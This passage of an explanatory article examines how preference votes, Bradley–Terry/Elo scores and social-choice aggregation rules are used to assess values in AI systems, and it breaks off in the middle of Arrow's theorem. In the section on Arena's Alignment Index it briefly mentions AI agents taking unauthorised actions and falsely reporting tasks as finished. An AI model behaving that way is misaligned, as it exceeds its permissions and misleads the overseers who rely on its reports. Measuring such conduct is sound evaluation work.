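# Preference-based evaluation of values in AI systems

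## What a preference score is and how it comes to stand for values

In preference-based evaluation, people called raters pick the AI system's answer they prefer or give each answer a mark, and a statistical procedure turns many of these judgments into one score for each system. Companies and the press use such scores to rank chatbots, and developers use the same kind of judgment to train them. Many researchers also treat preferences as evidence about values, meaning standards, such as honesty or fairness, by which a person or a system ranks actions across many situations.

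### From a vote to a number

Suppose a woman opens Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and asks whether she should report a friend at work who has been padding his expense claims to pay for his mother's care. Two answers appear side by side, without the names of the models that wrote them. One tells her to report him, because staying silent would make her complicit in the fraud. The other advises her to speak to him first, give him a week to put things right, and report him only if he refuses. She votes for the second answer. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the models' names only after she votes.

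The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and in January 2026 its operators shortened the name to Arena.

Her vote enters the official ranking only if she cast it while the models were anonymous, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that remove votes where the models' identity leaked, as well as votes from users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary. Since May 2026, Arena has also converted a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two randomly drawn models and counted those votes. It found that they were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

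The woman has made a pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two answers is better. Some evaluations also allow a tie. In others, raters give each answer a rating, which is a score on a fixed scale such as 0 to 100, or they give a ranking, which puts several answers in order. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. Ratings carry information that comparisons lose. In a comparison, a rater who would score the two answers 90 and 85 makes the same choice as one who would score them 80 and 10. But raters also use scales differently, and one person's 70 may be another's 90. Comparisons avoid this problem because they record only the order.

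To get from comparisons to scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each item one strength, here written s. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Inverting the formula gives the difference in strength from a model's win rate P, the share of comparisons it wins: s_i − s_j = ln(P / (1 − P)). If the model that advised a talk with the friend wins 64% of its comparisons with the other model, its odds of winning are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.78, or about 0.58.

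Leaderboards usually show strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Multiplying a difference in strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 200 points to every model would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged.

With hundreds of models on the list, most pairs meet rarely or never, so the fit has to compare them through shared opponents. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. Arena finds the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable by maximising the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual outcome. It favours pairs whose results should most reduce the uncertainty in the scores.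 It then weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that frequently drawn pairs do not dominate.

The site's launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), originally ranked models by Elo ratings. In chess, an Elo rating changes after every game, so the order of the games matters. The Bradley–Terry fit instead uses all the votes together. Arena also prefers it because extra terms are easy to add. It uses these terms for "style control", which separates the effect of features such as length and formatting from a model's strength. LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank* contains the code for the fit.

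In practice, score gaps at the top of the Arena rankings are small. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the general ranking for 16 to 22 November with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. A 24-point lead means odds of 1.15 to 1, so the formula predicts that Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 53 of every 100 votes between the two. It would win about 56 of every 100 against Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked 22nd with 1488 points.

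The woman's contribution is even smaller. For the week ending 6 September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5, then the leader, at 1507 points from 27,189 votes, with a margin of error of ±5 points. One more win against an equal opponent would raise such a score by about a hundredth of a point if the other models' strengths stayed fixed.

Her vote may also go to a model that never appears on the list. Companies can test unreleased versions on Arena under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticises this practice because it favours a few large developers.

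### What one vote may be taken to measure

At a minimum, the vote means that the woman liked one answer better than the other. She may have found it kinder in tone or easier to follow, or it may have matched what she had already decided to do. Arena asks only for this kind of preference, telling visitors to "decide which answer best fits your needs". IT之家 similarly cautions that its weekly list reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

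The vote may not be a moral judgment that speaking to the friend first is the right thing to do, because a person can like an answer without judging it right. The voter could believe that the sterner answer was correct and still vote against it because it asked her to do something painful. She could also think both courses morally acceptable and choose between the answers on the quality of the writing.

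A more ambitious step is to infer the rater's own values from the vote, for example that she puts loyalty to friends above honesty towards an employer. One choice is weak evidence for this, since a value has to show up in many situations. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) draws on an old distinction in economics and philosophy between revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, and ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and well informed. The two can differ because people act under constraints, trade one value off against another, or are unsure what they want. Li cites two decision experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

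Finally, a reader of the leaderboard may take the vote as evidence that the chatbot has a lasting disposition, such as to be merciful or to value loyalty. A leaderboard encourages this reading by putting the score beside the model's name. But the rater saw one answer to one question, and a different instruction to the same model might have produced the opposite advice. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) measured how much such instructions matter in *EigenBench*, a test in which language models judge one another's answers against written principles. They gave each of five models five different instructions, one neutral and the others asking for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate character. The instruction accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. The models therefore did carry something over from one instruction to the next, although a single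 line of instruction mattered more. The split depends on the choice of characters, since more similar characters would have left a larger share to the model.

Psychologists and survey researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Construct validity is separate from precision. Arena's margin of 5 points covers chance variation in the votes, and more votes will shrink it, but even a very precise score could measure liking while readers mistake it for a measure of moral judgment.

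To test construct validity, a researcher needs evidence from outside the score. If a score is supposed to measure honesty, models that score well should also do well on separate tests of honesty. The score should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the layout of the answer, and it should predict how the model behaves on questions outside the test. Evaluations of values often fail these checks. Li reports a 2025 study in which Khan and colleagues examined survey methods for measuring whether language models share a culture's values. The results were unstable and did not extrapolate from one topic to another, and instructions did not reliably steer a model towards a given culture. In some cases the apparent alignment came from the design of the evaluation.

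Arena itself no longer relies on votes alone to assess models' conduct. On 8 October 2026 it introduced a separate Alignment Index, based on sessions in which models carry out tasks as agents. The index counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and what Arena calls deceptive completion, where a model reports that it has finished a task when it has not. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on Arena's latest funding round, the first results placed several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A month earlier, Anthropic's models had held the first three places in the general ranking by votes. The two lists cover different tasks and partly different versions of the models, so the change in order is weak evidence that popularity and reliability diverge. Arena's decision to add a second measure is more telling, because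 its business grew out of votes.

### Three designs

A single vote is ambiguous, so evaluators have changed who chooses and what they choose between. Chang and colleagues compare several ranking systems by the question each is used to answer, and their comparison yields three basic designs.

In free voting, as on Arena, raters ask their own questions and judge the answers by whatever standard they like. A high score means that people tend to prefer a model's answers to those of other models. Free voting covers a wide range of real requests, but the reasons for each vote remain unknown. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that people use chatbots with different aims, and some want brevity where others want thoroughness. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the voter, which affects both what anyone can recover from the votes and which rule to choose for combining them.

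Other evaluations fix the standard in advance. The evaluator writes down a value, or a constitution (a list of principles for judging answers), and asks a person or a judge model (a language model used in place of a human rater) which answer meets it better. In EigenBench, the judge model sees the constitution, but the models that write the answers do not know the criteria. For the expense claims, the evaluator might ask which answer shows more kindness, and the result could well differ from the woman's vote. Such a score measures something more clearly defined than a free vote does, though it still depends on how the judge understands kindness.

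In the remaining design, the model under test makes the choices. LitmusValues, which Chiu and colleagues developed in 2025, presents a model with dilemmas that set one value against another. If the model had to decide whether to report the friend, its choice would count as a win for honesty or for loyalty, and the wins over many dilemmas would rank that model's values. Human liking plays no part in the choice. Someone still has to decide which value each course of action represents, and a model's choice in a written dilemma may not match how it acts elsewhere.

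All three designs can report their results in Elo points, which makes unlike quantities look alike. On Arena a gap in points translates into a win rate between two models. EigenBench starts from t_j, the share of trust that model j receives from the whole group of N models, and converts it as follows:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j)

A model with an average share gets 1500 points, and one with twice the average share gets about 1620. A 1500 on this scale is unrelated to a 1500 on Arena. In LitmusValues, values compete instead of models, so the points belong to the values.

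### How preferences came to stand for values

Preference judgments are used to train AI systems as well as evaluate them, and much of the habit of treating them as values comes from training. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to predict, as one number, how much people will like an answer. Its developers show it many pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one the rater chose, and adjust it until the chosen answer tends to get the higher number. The usual method applies the Bradley–Terry formula again, but assigns a strength to each answer instead of each chatbot. The developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way of pursuing "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human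 values. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, learns from preference data without a separate reward model. Public votes can also influence development, since Arena shares some of its users' feedback with developers, and LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones are released.

The reasoning for treating preferences as evidence of values comes largely from economics. The theory of revealed preference holds that an observer can infer what people want from what they choose. Smart and colleagues call the version of this idea in AI research "preferentist", a label they take from the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors. This version assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training on preference data is a sound way to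 make AI safe.

The approach has some merit because values are hard to observe, choices are easy to record, and a particular preference can be an instance of a broader value. Li gives the example of people who prefer a model to explain how it reached a decision, which may express a general concern for explainability. One objection is that people may prefer something because they are misinformed or have adapted to poor circumstances, so their preferences may not reflect their values. Another is that preferences belong to individuals, while some of the standards an AI system ought to meet belong to a role. Li observes that in a hospital, nurses may emphasize holistic care and physicians may emphasize accurate diagnosis, and that pooling their preferences would blur the difference.

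In a review that appeared in August 2026, Smart and colleagues examined how far researchers state or defend these assumptions. They began with four highly cited papers on learning from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

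| Question about each paper | Finding | Agreement between readers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 89% | 0.54 |
| Does it take values as preferences or as principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it state whose values it means? | 91% name no specific group | 80% | 0.30 |
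| Does it give the number of raters? | 29 of 94 papers do | 64% | 0.06 |

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same, as they are here, so the modest values in the middle rows are less of a problem than they look. The best-supported findings are that most papers treat values as measurable and use preferences as a proxy for them. The finding on definitions is somewhat less certain, because readers can reasonably disagree about what counts as describing a value.

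The 82% figure also depends on the choice of starting papers. All four deal with learning from human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to take the same approach. The figure therefore describes an influential branch of research up to 2024, and it would probably be lower in a sample that started from moral philosophy or the study of culture.

The review is least reliable about the raters. Smart and colleagues report that 29 papers gave the number of raters and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. These figures can't both be right, because 29 papers would make up the remaining 23% only if about 126 papers had human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The readers' agreement on this question was also close to chance. Papers that gave a number usually had fewer than 100 raters, though one had 13,000.

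In one of the four starting papers, Ouyang and colleagues were careful to specify whose preferences they used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models in 2022. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

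## What comparison data can identify in theory

Ouyang and colleagues warned about whose preferences their raters' judgments represented. Suppose instead that the whole public votes, everyone reads both answers carefully, and the number of votes is unlimited. The evaluator then knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data this good would leave only one possible value for it. Much of what people want to know about values is not identifiable from ordinary votes, but asking raters a slightly different question often makes it identifiable.

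### No zero point and no fixed unit

Comparison data identify only the differences between Bradley–Terry strengths, so a ranking cannot show whether its top model is acceptable. For example, if a woman asked about her friend's expense claims, one chatbot might advise her to blackmail him, another to forge his receipts, and a third to start padding her own claims. Voters would still prefer one of these answers, perhaps by a wide margin, and the chatbot that wrote it would rank first.

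According to *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), comparisons identify the order of the answers but not a zero point, a scale or the distances between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this kind of ambiguity as unproblematic, since shifting or stretching all the scores leaves the preference order intact. The ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who must pick one of the three answers, but someone deciding whether to let any of the chatbots advise the public needs the zero point. An evaluator can supply one by asking whether each answer is acceptable, or by adding to the comparisons a reference answer that people have already judged barely acceptable.

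The unit is also uncertain. Write r for how good raters take an answer to be, and η for how decisively they vote when two answers differ by a given amount:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(r_A − r_B)))

The votes determine only the product η(r_A − r_B). If A wins 73% of the time, the product is 1, which could mean a gap of 1 with η = 1 or a gap of 0.1 with η = 10. A big lead in points may therefore come from a trivial difference that every rater notices, such as a spelling mistake.

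### A slight lean or a divided public

A 73% win rate for A also fits two quite different publics, which the data can't distinguish if each person votes only once. In one, everyone would choose A 73% of the time. In the other, 73% of people would always choose A and the other 27% would always choose B.

Asking each person to vote again on the same pair would distinguish a public where everyone leans slightly towards A from the divided public, provided that people did not repeat their first vote from memory. If everyone leans slightly towards A, about 53% would vote for A twice, 7% for B twice and 39% once for each, whereas nobody in the divided public would switch.

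The distinction matters because some people may have much more at stake than others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the observed share of votes as an average over the population:

P(A beats B) = average over all people i of F(r_i(A) − r_i(B))

Here r_i(A) is the value of answer A to person i, and F converts a difference in value into a chance of voting for A. In the Bradley–Terry model, F flattens towards 0 and 1, so a very strong preference affects the vote total barely more than a moderate one. Suppose 77% of people prefer A by 3 units and 23% prefer B by 12. A again wins 73% of the votes, yet B gives people nearly half a unit more on average. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, unless F is a straight line, votes cannot reliably identify the answer with the higher average benefit, even with only two answers. The argument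 assumes that different people's gains can be measured on a common scale.

More decisive raters make this problem worse. When raters waver over small differences, their wavering gives some information about how much they care, and perfectly decisive raters don't provide it. Halpern and colleagues cite a bound by Gölz and colleagues for the case in which each person makes one comparison and values run from 0 to 1. When raters are very decisive (large η), any method of choosing answers will, for some population, deliver at most about 2/η of the best achievable average benefit, or about a tenth when η is 20.

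What comparison data can identify depends on how many comparisons each person makes. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of features, such as brevity and warmth, and each person by a list of weights on those features. It assumes that people choose the answer with the higher weighted total. In this model, one comparison per person identifies the average weights but not how much the weights vary between people.

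Tracking each person's choices across several comparisons can distinguish groups whose overall vote shares are identical. Suppose one group cares only about length, with half wanting short answers and half wanting long ones, and another cares only about warmth, with half wanting more of it and half less. Both groups split 50–50 on any pair of answers that differ in both length and warmth. But suppose each person chooses between a short, warm answer and a long, cold one, and then between a short, cold answer and a long, warm one. Each person in the first group picks the short answer twice or the long answer twice, while each person in the second picks one short answer and one long one.

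Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, and that one is enough if people also indicate whether their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues point to two other ways to get the missing information: asking people to pick the best of three answers, and recording how long they take to decide.

Ge and colleagues also find that one comparison per person is enough to choose the answer with the highest average benefit, which appears to contradict Halpern and colleagues. The results differ because Ge and colleagues assume that every person's list of weights has the same overall size, so nobody cares more than anybody else, and that the evaluator can ask about any combination of features. The first assumption provides information about intensity that the votes don't.

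### Different publics with identical results

With three or more answers, comparison data may not identify even the order in which people rank them. Suppose answer A advises reporting the friend at once, B advises talking to him first, and C advises saying nothing. Two populations rank them as follows.

| Order, best to worst | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 20% |
| A, C, B | – | 20% |
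| B, A, C | – | 20% |
| B, C, A | – | 20% |
| C, A, B | – | 20% |
| C, B, A | 40% | – |

In X, the 60% who hold the first order prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the other 40% prefer the reverse each time. In Y, three of the five groups prefer A to B, three prefer B to C and three prefer A to C. Every pairwise result is therefore 60–40 in both populations.

The two publics are very different. X has two opposed camps, but everyone ranks talking to the friend (B) second. In Y, 40% rank it first and another 40% rank it last. An evaluator could not learn from any number of votes on these three pairs whether B was an acceptable compromise or a divisive favourite.

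A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same scores to both populations, with A about 47 Elo points above B and B about 47 above C. It doesn't match the votes exactly. If A beats B and B beats C by 60–40, the formula implies that A should beat C by 69–31. The fit therefore compromises, predicting 57% for A over B and for B over C, and 63% for A over C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that, when the model's assumptions are false, fitting it amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the actual ones, as measured by KL divergence. An evaluator could learn from the misfit that no single scale describes these voters, but could not use it to tell X from Y, because it is equally large in both.

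Pairwise results still limit how many people can rank each answer first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that an answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any rival, because everyone who ranks it first votes for it against every rival. A can therefore be the first choice of at most 60% of people, and B and C of at most 40% each. B is the first choice of the full 40% of people in Y but of nobody in X. To distinguish the two populations, the evaluator could ask the same person to compare A with B and then B with C, since 40% of people in Y would choose B both times and nobody in X would.

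Haghtalab and colleagues construct a larger case with six chatbots, a to f, in which every pairwise result is again 60–40. In the first population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. The second population has ten equal groups with different rankings, all with f in fourth place. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c at the top in both cases. If users try only those three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first population see only the three models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, which requires a ranking to represent large groups near the top. Meeting this requirement takes several comparisons from each user.

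### When two reasons always go together

A vote does not record the reason for it. Suppose that in every pair the more honest answer is also the longer one, perhaps because honesty requires caveats. Let the difference in strength between two answers be

s_A − s_B = w_h × (difference in honesty) + w_l × (difference in length)

where w_h and w_l are the weights that raters put on honesty and length. If the honest answer is always one unit more honest and one unit longer, the votes identify only the sum w_h + w_l. Three kinds of rater with a sum of 1 illustrate the problem. The table gives the share of votes that the honest answer would win.

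| Weights on honesty and length | Honest answer is longer | Answers are equally long | Honest answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0: wants honesty | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0 and 1: wants length | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 and −1: wants honesty and brevity | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A few hundred votes on pairs from the last column would separate the three explanations, but even ten million on pairs from the first column would not. Ge and colleagues formally require that, for every direction in the space of features, the evaluator can find a pair of answers that differ in that direction. If honesty and length always vary together, no pair can separate their effects, and the proofs of identifiability no longer apply.

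Arena's style control depends on the same condition. It can estimate the effect of length only because its votes include pairs in which the longer answer was otherwise no better. It also adjusts only for features that Arena measures, and an honest answer may differ from a dishonest one in confidence or warmth as well as in length. Test designers can deliberately break the correlation between values and surface features, as the Deep Value Benchmark does.

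### Values and errors of judgment

A rater who cares about honesty may still vote for a dishonest answer because she missed the lie. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the case in which raters' attention varies from one question to another. A win rate near 50% could mean that people do not care about the difference between two answers or that they did not notice it. The paper proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate how good people find an answer, how attentive they were and what they choose by default. In some cases, the Bradley–Terry fit reverses people's true ranking. When attention is low, the information in each label grows with the square of attention, so raters who are half as attentive must provide about four times as many labels to give the same information.

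Attentive raters can make mistakes too, and their mistakes pose a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only her policy π, the actions she takes in each situation, and must infer a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

The woman who voted for the gentler advice about her friend may value loyalty and have chosen in line with it. Or she may value honesty above loyalty but have voted as she did because reporting him would be unpleasant. She might value neither and vote out of habit. She could even want the harshest answer and systematically choose the opposite of what she wants. All four explanations predict the same vote. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function,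 so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values.

Preferring the simplest of these explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds only a short instruction to the program, so the explanation that a person pursues her goals competently is about as simple as the explanation that she pursues the opposite goals perversely. Explanations without any realistic psychology are even simpler, such as that she wants exactly whatever she does, or that she wants nothing and acts on a fixed list of responses. A realistic account of human biases takes more code than either. These results hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could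 design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, or assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation. People make such assumptions constantly when they judge one another irrational, and their judgments often agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make good use of their limited time, memory and attention. This makes the perverse explanations implausible and gives more weight to choices that people have thought over. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly those of evolution.

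The proposal seems a sensible way to choose among explanations, but it does not overturn the theorem, because it adds the kind of assumption the theorem requires. An evaluator could instead point out the lie to the rater and let her vote again. Treating the second vote as the truer guide to her values also requires such an assumption, namely that informed choices reveal values better than uninformed ones. Most people would accept this assumption, but the votes do not establish it.

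### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) drops the assumption made so far that each person has a single set of preferences. In its model, a person judges a decision rule, meaning the whole pattern of a system's decisions across all cases, by several priorities. The rule F has a score u_j(F) on each priority j, and each priority has a weight ω_j, with the weights adding up to 1.

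Now ask this person whether the system should choose y or y′ in one particular case. For each priority, she considers how much the score would change if the system switched from y′ to y in that case and did the same as before everywhere else. The answer may depend on what the system does elsewhere, which the question leaves open, so she has to combine her answers across all the possible rules. She then adds up the weighted evidence for y, called s⁺, and the weighted evidence for y′, called s⁻. Two quantities determine her state of mind:

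r = s⁺ + s⁻ (how much is at stake)

κ = s⁺ − s⁻ (how clearly the evidence favours y)

If r falls below a threshold τ_r, she is indifferent. If enough is at stake but |κ| is less than τ_κ × r, she is conflicted. Otherwise she has a clear preference. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which both thresholds are zero and the assessment of each case under every priority does not depend on the other cases.

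Equality is a priority that depends on other cases. Suppose a rule decides which of two people, a or b, gets each of two identical goods. An egalitarian wants each person to get one, so she would give the first good to a if b is getting the second, and to b if a is getting it. When she judges the first good alone, these two possibilities cancel out, and her vote does not reflect her egalitarianism. Now suppose she gives equality 90% of the weight and helping a, who is her relative, the other 10%. Her votes reflect only the smaller priority, so a system that learns from them gives both goods to a. By her own priorities, that rule scores 0.10, while the best rule scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of single-case comparisons can reveal the weight of this kind of priority, even if the evaluator knows that such a priority may exist.

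Some familiar demands on chatbots are about consistency across answers, such as treating jokes about two political parties alike. Whether a chatbot should tell a joke about one party then depends on how it handles the same joke about the other, so raters cannot express this demand by voting on one answer. The evaluator would have to show them both cases together or ask them directly what pattern they want.

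A separate problem arises when raters are torn between options but have to choose. Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews in which people had talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the interviews, and in eight the signs appeared in at least two of the three choices. They then simulated people who weighed five features of five candidates and, when undecided, flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights lost at most 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but 39% in the worst single case.

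Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided helped a great deal. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner's error (at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers was worse still, with an error of 0.34. Letting people also distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference.

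The simulation's setup favours offering an "I can't decide" option in two ways. The simulated people report indecision accurately, whereas real raters might use the option to avoid effort, and an algorithm picks the most informative question each time. Forced choices did better at the highest levels of indecision. Still, there is a plausible reason for the gain from offering the option. Choosing it indicates that the person judges the two answers to be close, which a forced vote does not reveal.

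### Preferences as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why filling these gaps would still not turn preferences into values. A preference, whether a liking or a considered judgment, only ranks two options and doesn't show why one is better. Values such as honesty and helpfulness include what makes an option better. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for example, a person must work out what the user was trying to do and whether the answer advanced that goal.

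On this view, people construct preferences from values and other reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a person first evaluates the options by each relevant value, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and finally decides. The weighing may fail. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good.

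A record of the final choice omits the first two steps, which we need to predict what the person would endorse in a new situation. If the woman preferred the gentle advice because her friend was paying for his mother's care, she might prefer the stern advice for a colleague who was paying for a holiday. If she preferred it because she dislikes confrontation, she might choose the gentle advice again.

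Given all this, the best defence of preference data is a more modest claim. Halpern and colleagues observe that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. Someone who could not write down a rule for tactful honesty may still pick it out reliably when she sees two answers side by side. Her choices then contain knowledge that a written principle would miss.

Despite their criticism, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a version of this view. They point out that developers often ask raters which answer is more truthful or less harmful, and that the replies are judgments about a standard even when the developers call them preferences. A model can learn an approximation of the standard from such judgments. More generally, they describe people's reported preferences as "simply information as to what we truly care about". They also accept a single score for narrow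 tasks, such as planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people readily trade considerations off against each other.

Economists have offered a different defence, which is that preferences can stand in for welfare. As Li explains, theories of preference satisfaction hold that people are generally better off when they get what they prefer. This argument supports using votes to find out which answers serve users, but it does little to show which standards those users hold.

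Treating preferences as evidence is more convincing, and it is compatible with the mathematical results. Preferences can be useful evidence without being conclusive, and evaluators can close several of the gaps by asking each person more than one question or choosing better pairs to compare. But evidence about a standard has to come from people who can apply that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters do not notice certain demeaning images or antisemitic tropes, their pooled judgments of harmfulness will not reflect them either.

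The wording of the question matters just as much. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories. Their replies are good evidence of what they would enjoy but poor evidence of whether they think a chatbot should generate such stories. Arena asks visitors to choose the answer that best fits their needs, which is closer to asking what they would enjoy.

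## How the aggregation rule changes the ranking

After collecting people's judgments, an evaluator must choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns them into one score or ranking. Reasonable rules can rank different answers first given the same judgments. Scholars have compared such rules since the eighteenth century in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and researchers now apply its results to leaderboards and reward models.

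### Five rules and one set of raters

The earlier example had three answers about the friend's expense claims: report him at once (A), talk to him first (B) or say nothing (C). Of 100 raters, 55 rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A.

A beats B by 55 votes to 45, and it beats C by the same margin. That makes A the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. The Borda count gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it, and adds the points across voters. A gets 2 points from each of the 55 voters, for a total of 110. B gets 1 point from each of the 55 and 2 from each of the other 45, for a total of 145. C gets 45, so B wins.

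A Bradley–Terry fit also puts B first if the evaluator compares all three pairs equally often. The best-fitting strengths are those at which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

sum over all rivals j of n_ij × P(i beats j) = total wins of i

Here n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. When every n_ij is the same, an answer with more wins must have a higher strength, so the fit orders the answers by total wins. If all 100 raters judge every pair, the totals are 110, 145 and 45, the same as the Borda points. The fit puts B 92 Elo points above A, which implies that B would win 63% of votes between the two, but B wins only 45%.

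Suppose the raters also score each answer from 0 to 100. The 55 rate A at 90, B at 40 and C at 10, and the 45 rate A at 30, B at 60 and C at 50. One rule scores each answer by its mean rating across all raters. Another protects the worst-off group by using the lower of the two groups' means.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals beaten by majority vote | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 110 | 145 | 45 | B |
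| Bradley–Terry, in Elo points relative to A | 0 | +92 | −172 | B |
| Mean rating | 63 | 49 | 28 | A |
| Mean rating in the less satisfied group | 30 | 40 | 10 | B |

Mean ratings depend on how strongly people feel. If the 55 had given B 80 points instead of 40, nobody's ranking would have changed, but B's mean would have risen to 71 and B would have won. The worst-off rule requires the evaluator to decide who the groups are, and it can let a very small group decide the result. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes a milder version that maximises the average provided every group reaches a minimum. Here, A would win with a minimum of 25, but only B would qualify with a minimum of 35.

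Every rater ranks C below B, yet without C, A would come first under both Borda and Bradley–Terry, with a lead of 35 Elo points under the latter. C helps B because B beats it 100–0, while A beats it only 55–45. A defender of the Borda count could reply that C reveals something about intensity, since the 45 raters who prefer B to A rank C between the two, while the 55 who prefer A rank C below both. But that evidence depends on which answers are on the list, so whoever draws up the list can change the result.

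The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the evaluator compared A with B more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, an unweighted Bradley–Terry fit to the same raters would put A first. Arena counteracts this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair is chosen for comparison. The pairs then count about equally, which brings Arena's ranking close to a Borda count.

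### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Raters' preferences may not produce a Condorcet winner, which many people would say should come first. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No ranking agrees with all three majorities in this Condorcet cycle. Borda and Bradley–Terry give the three answers equal scores, so a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that raters found the answers equally good.

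In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
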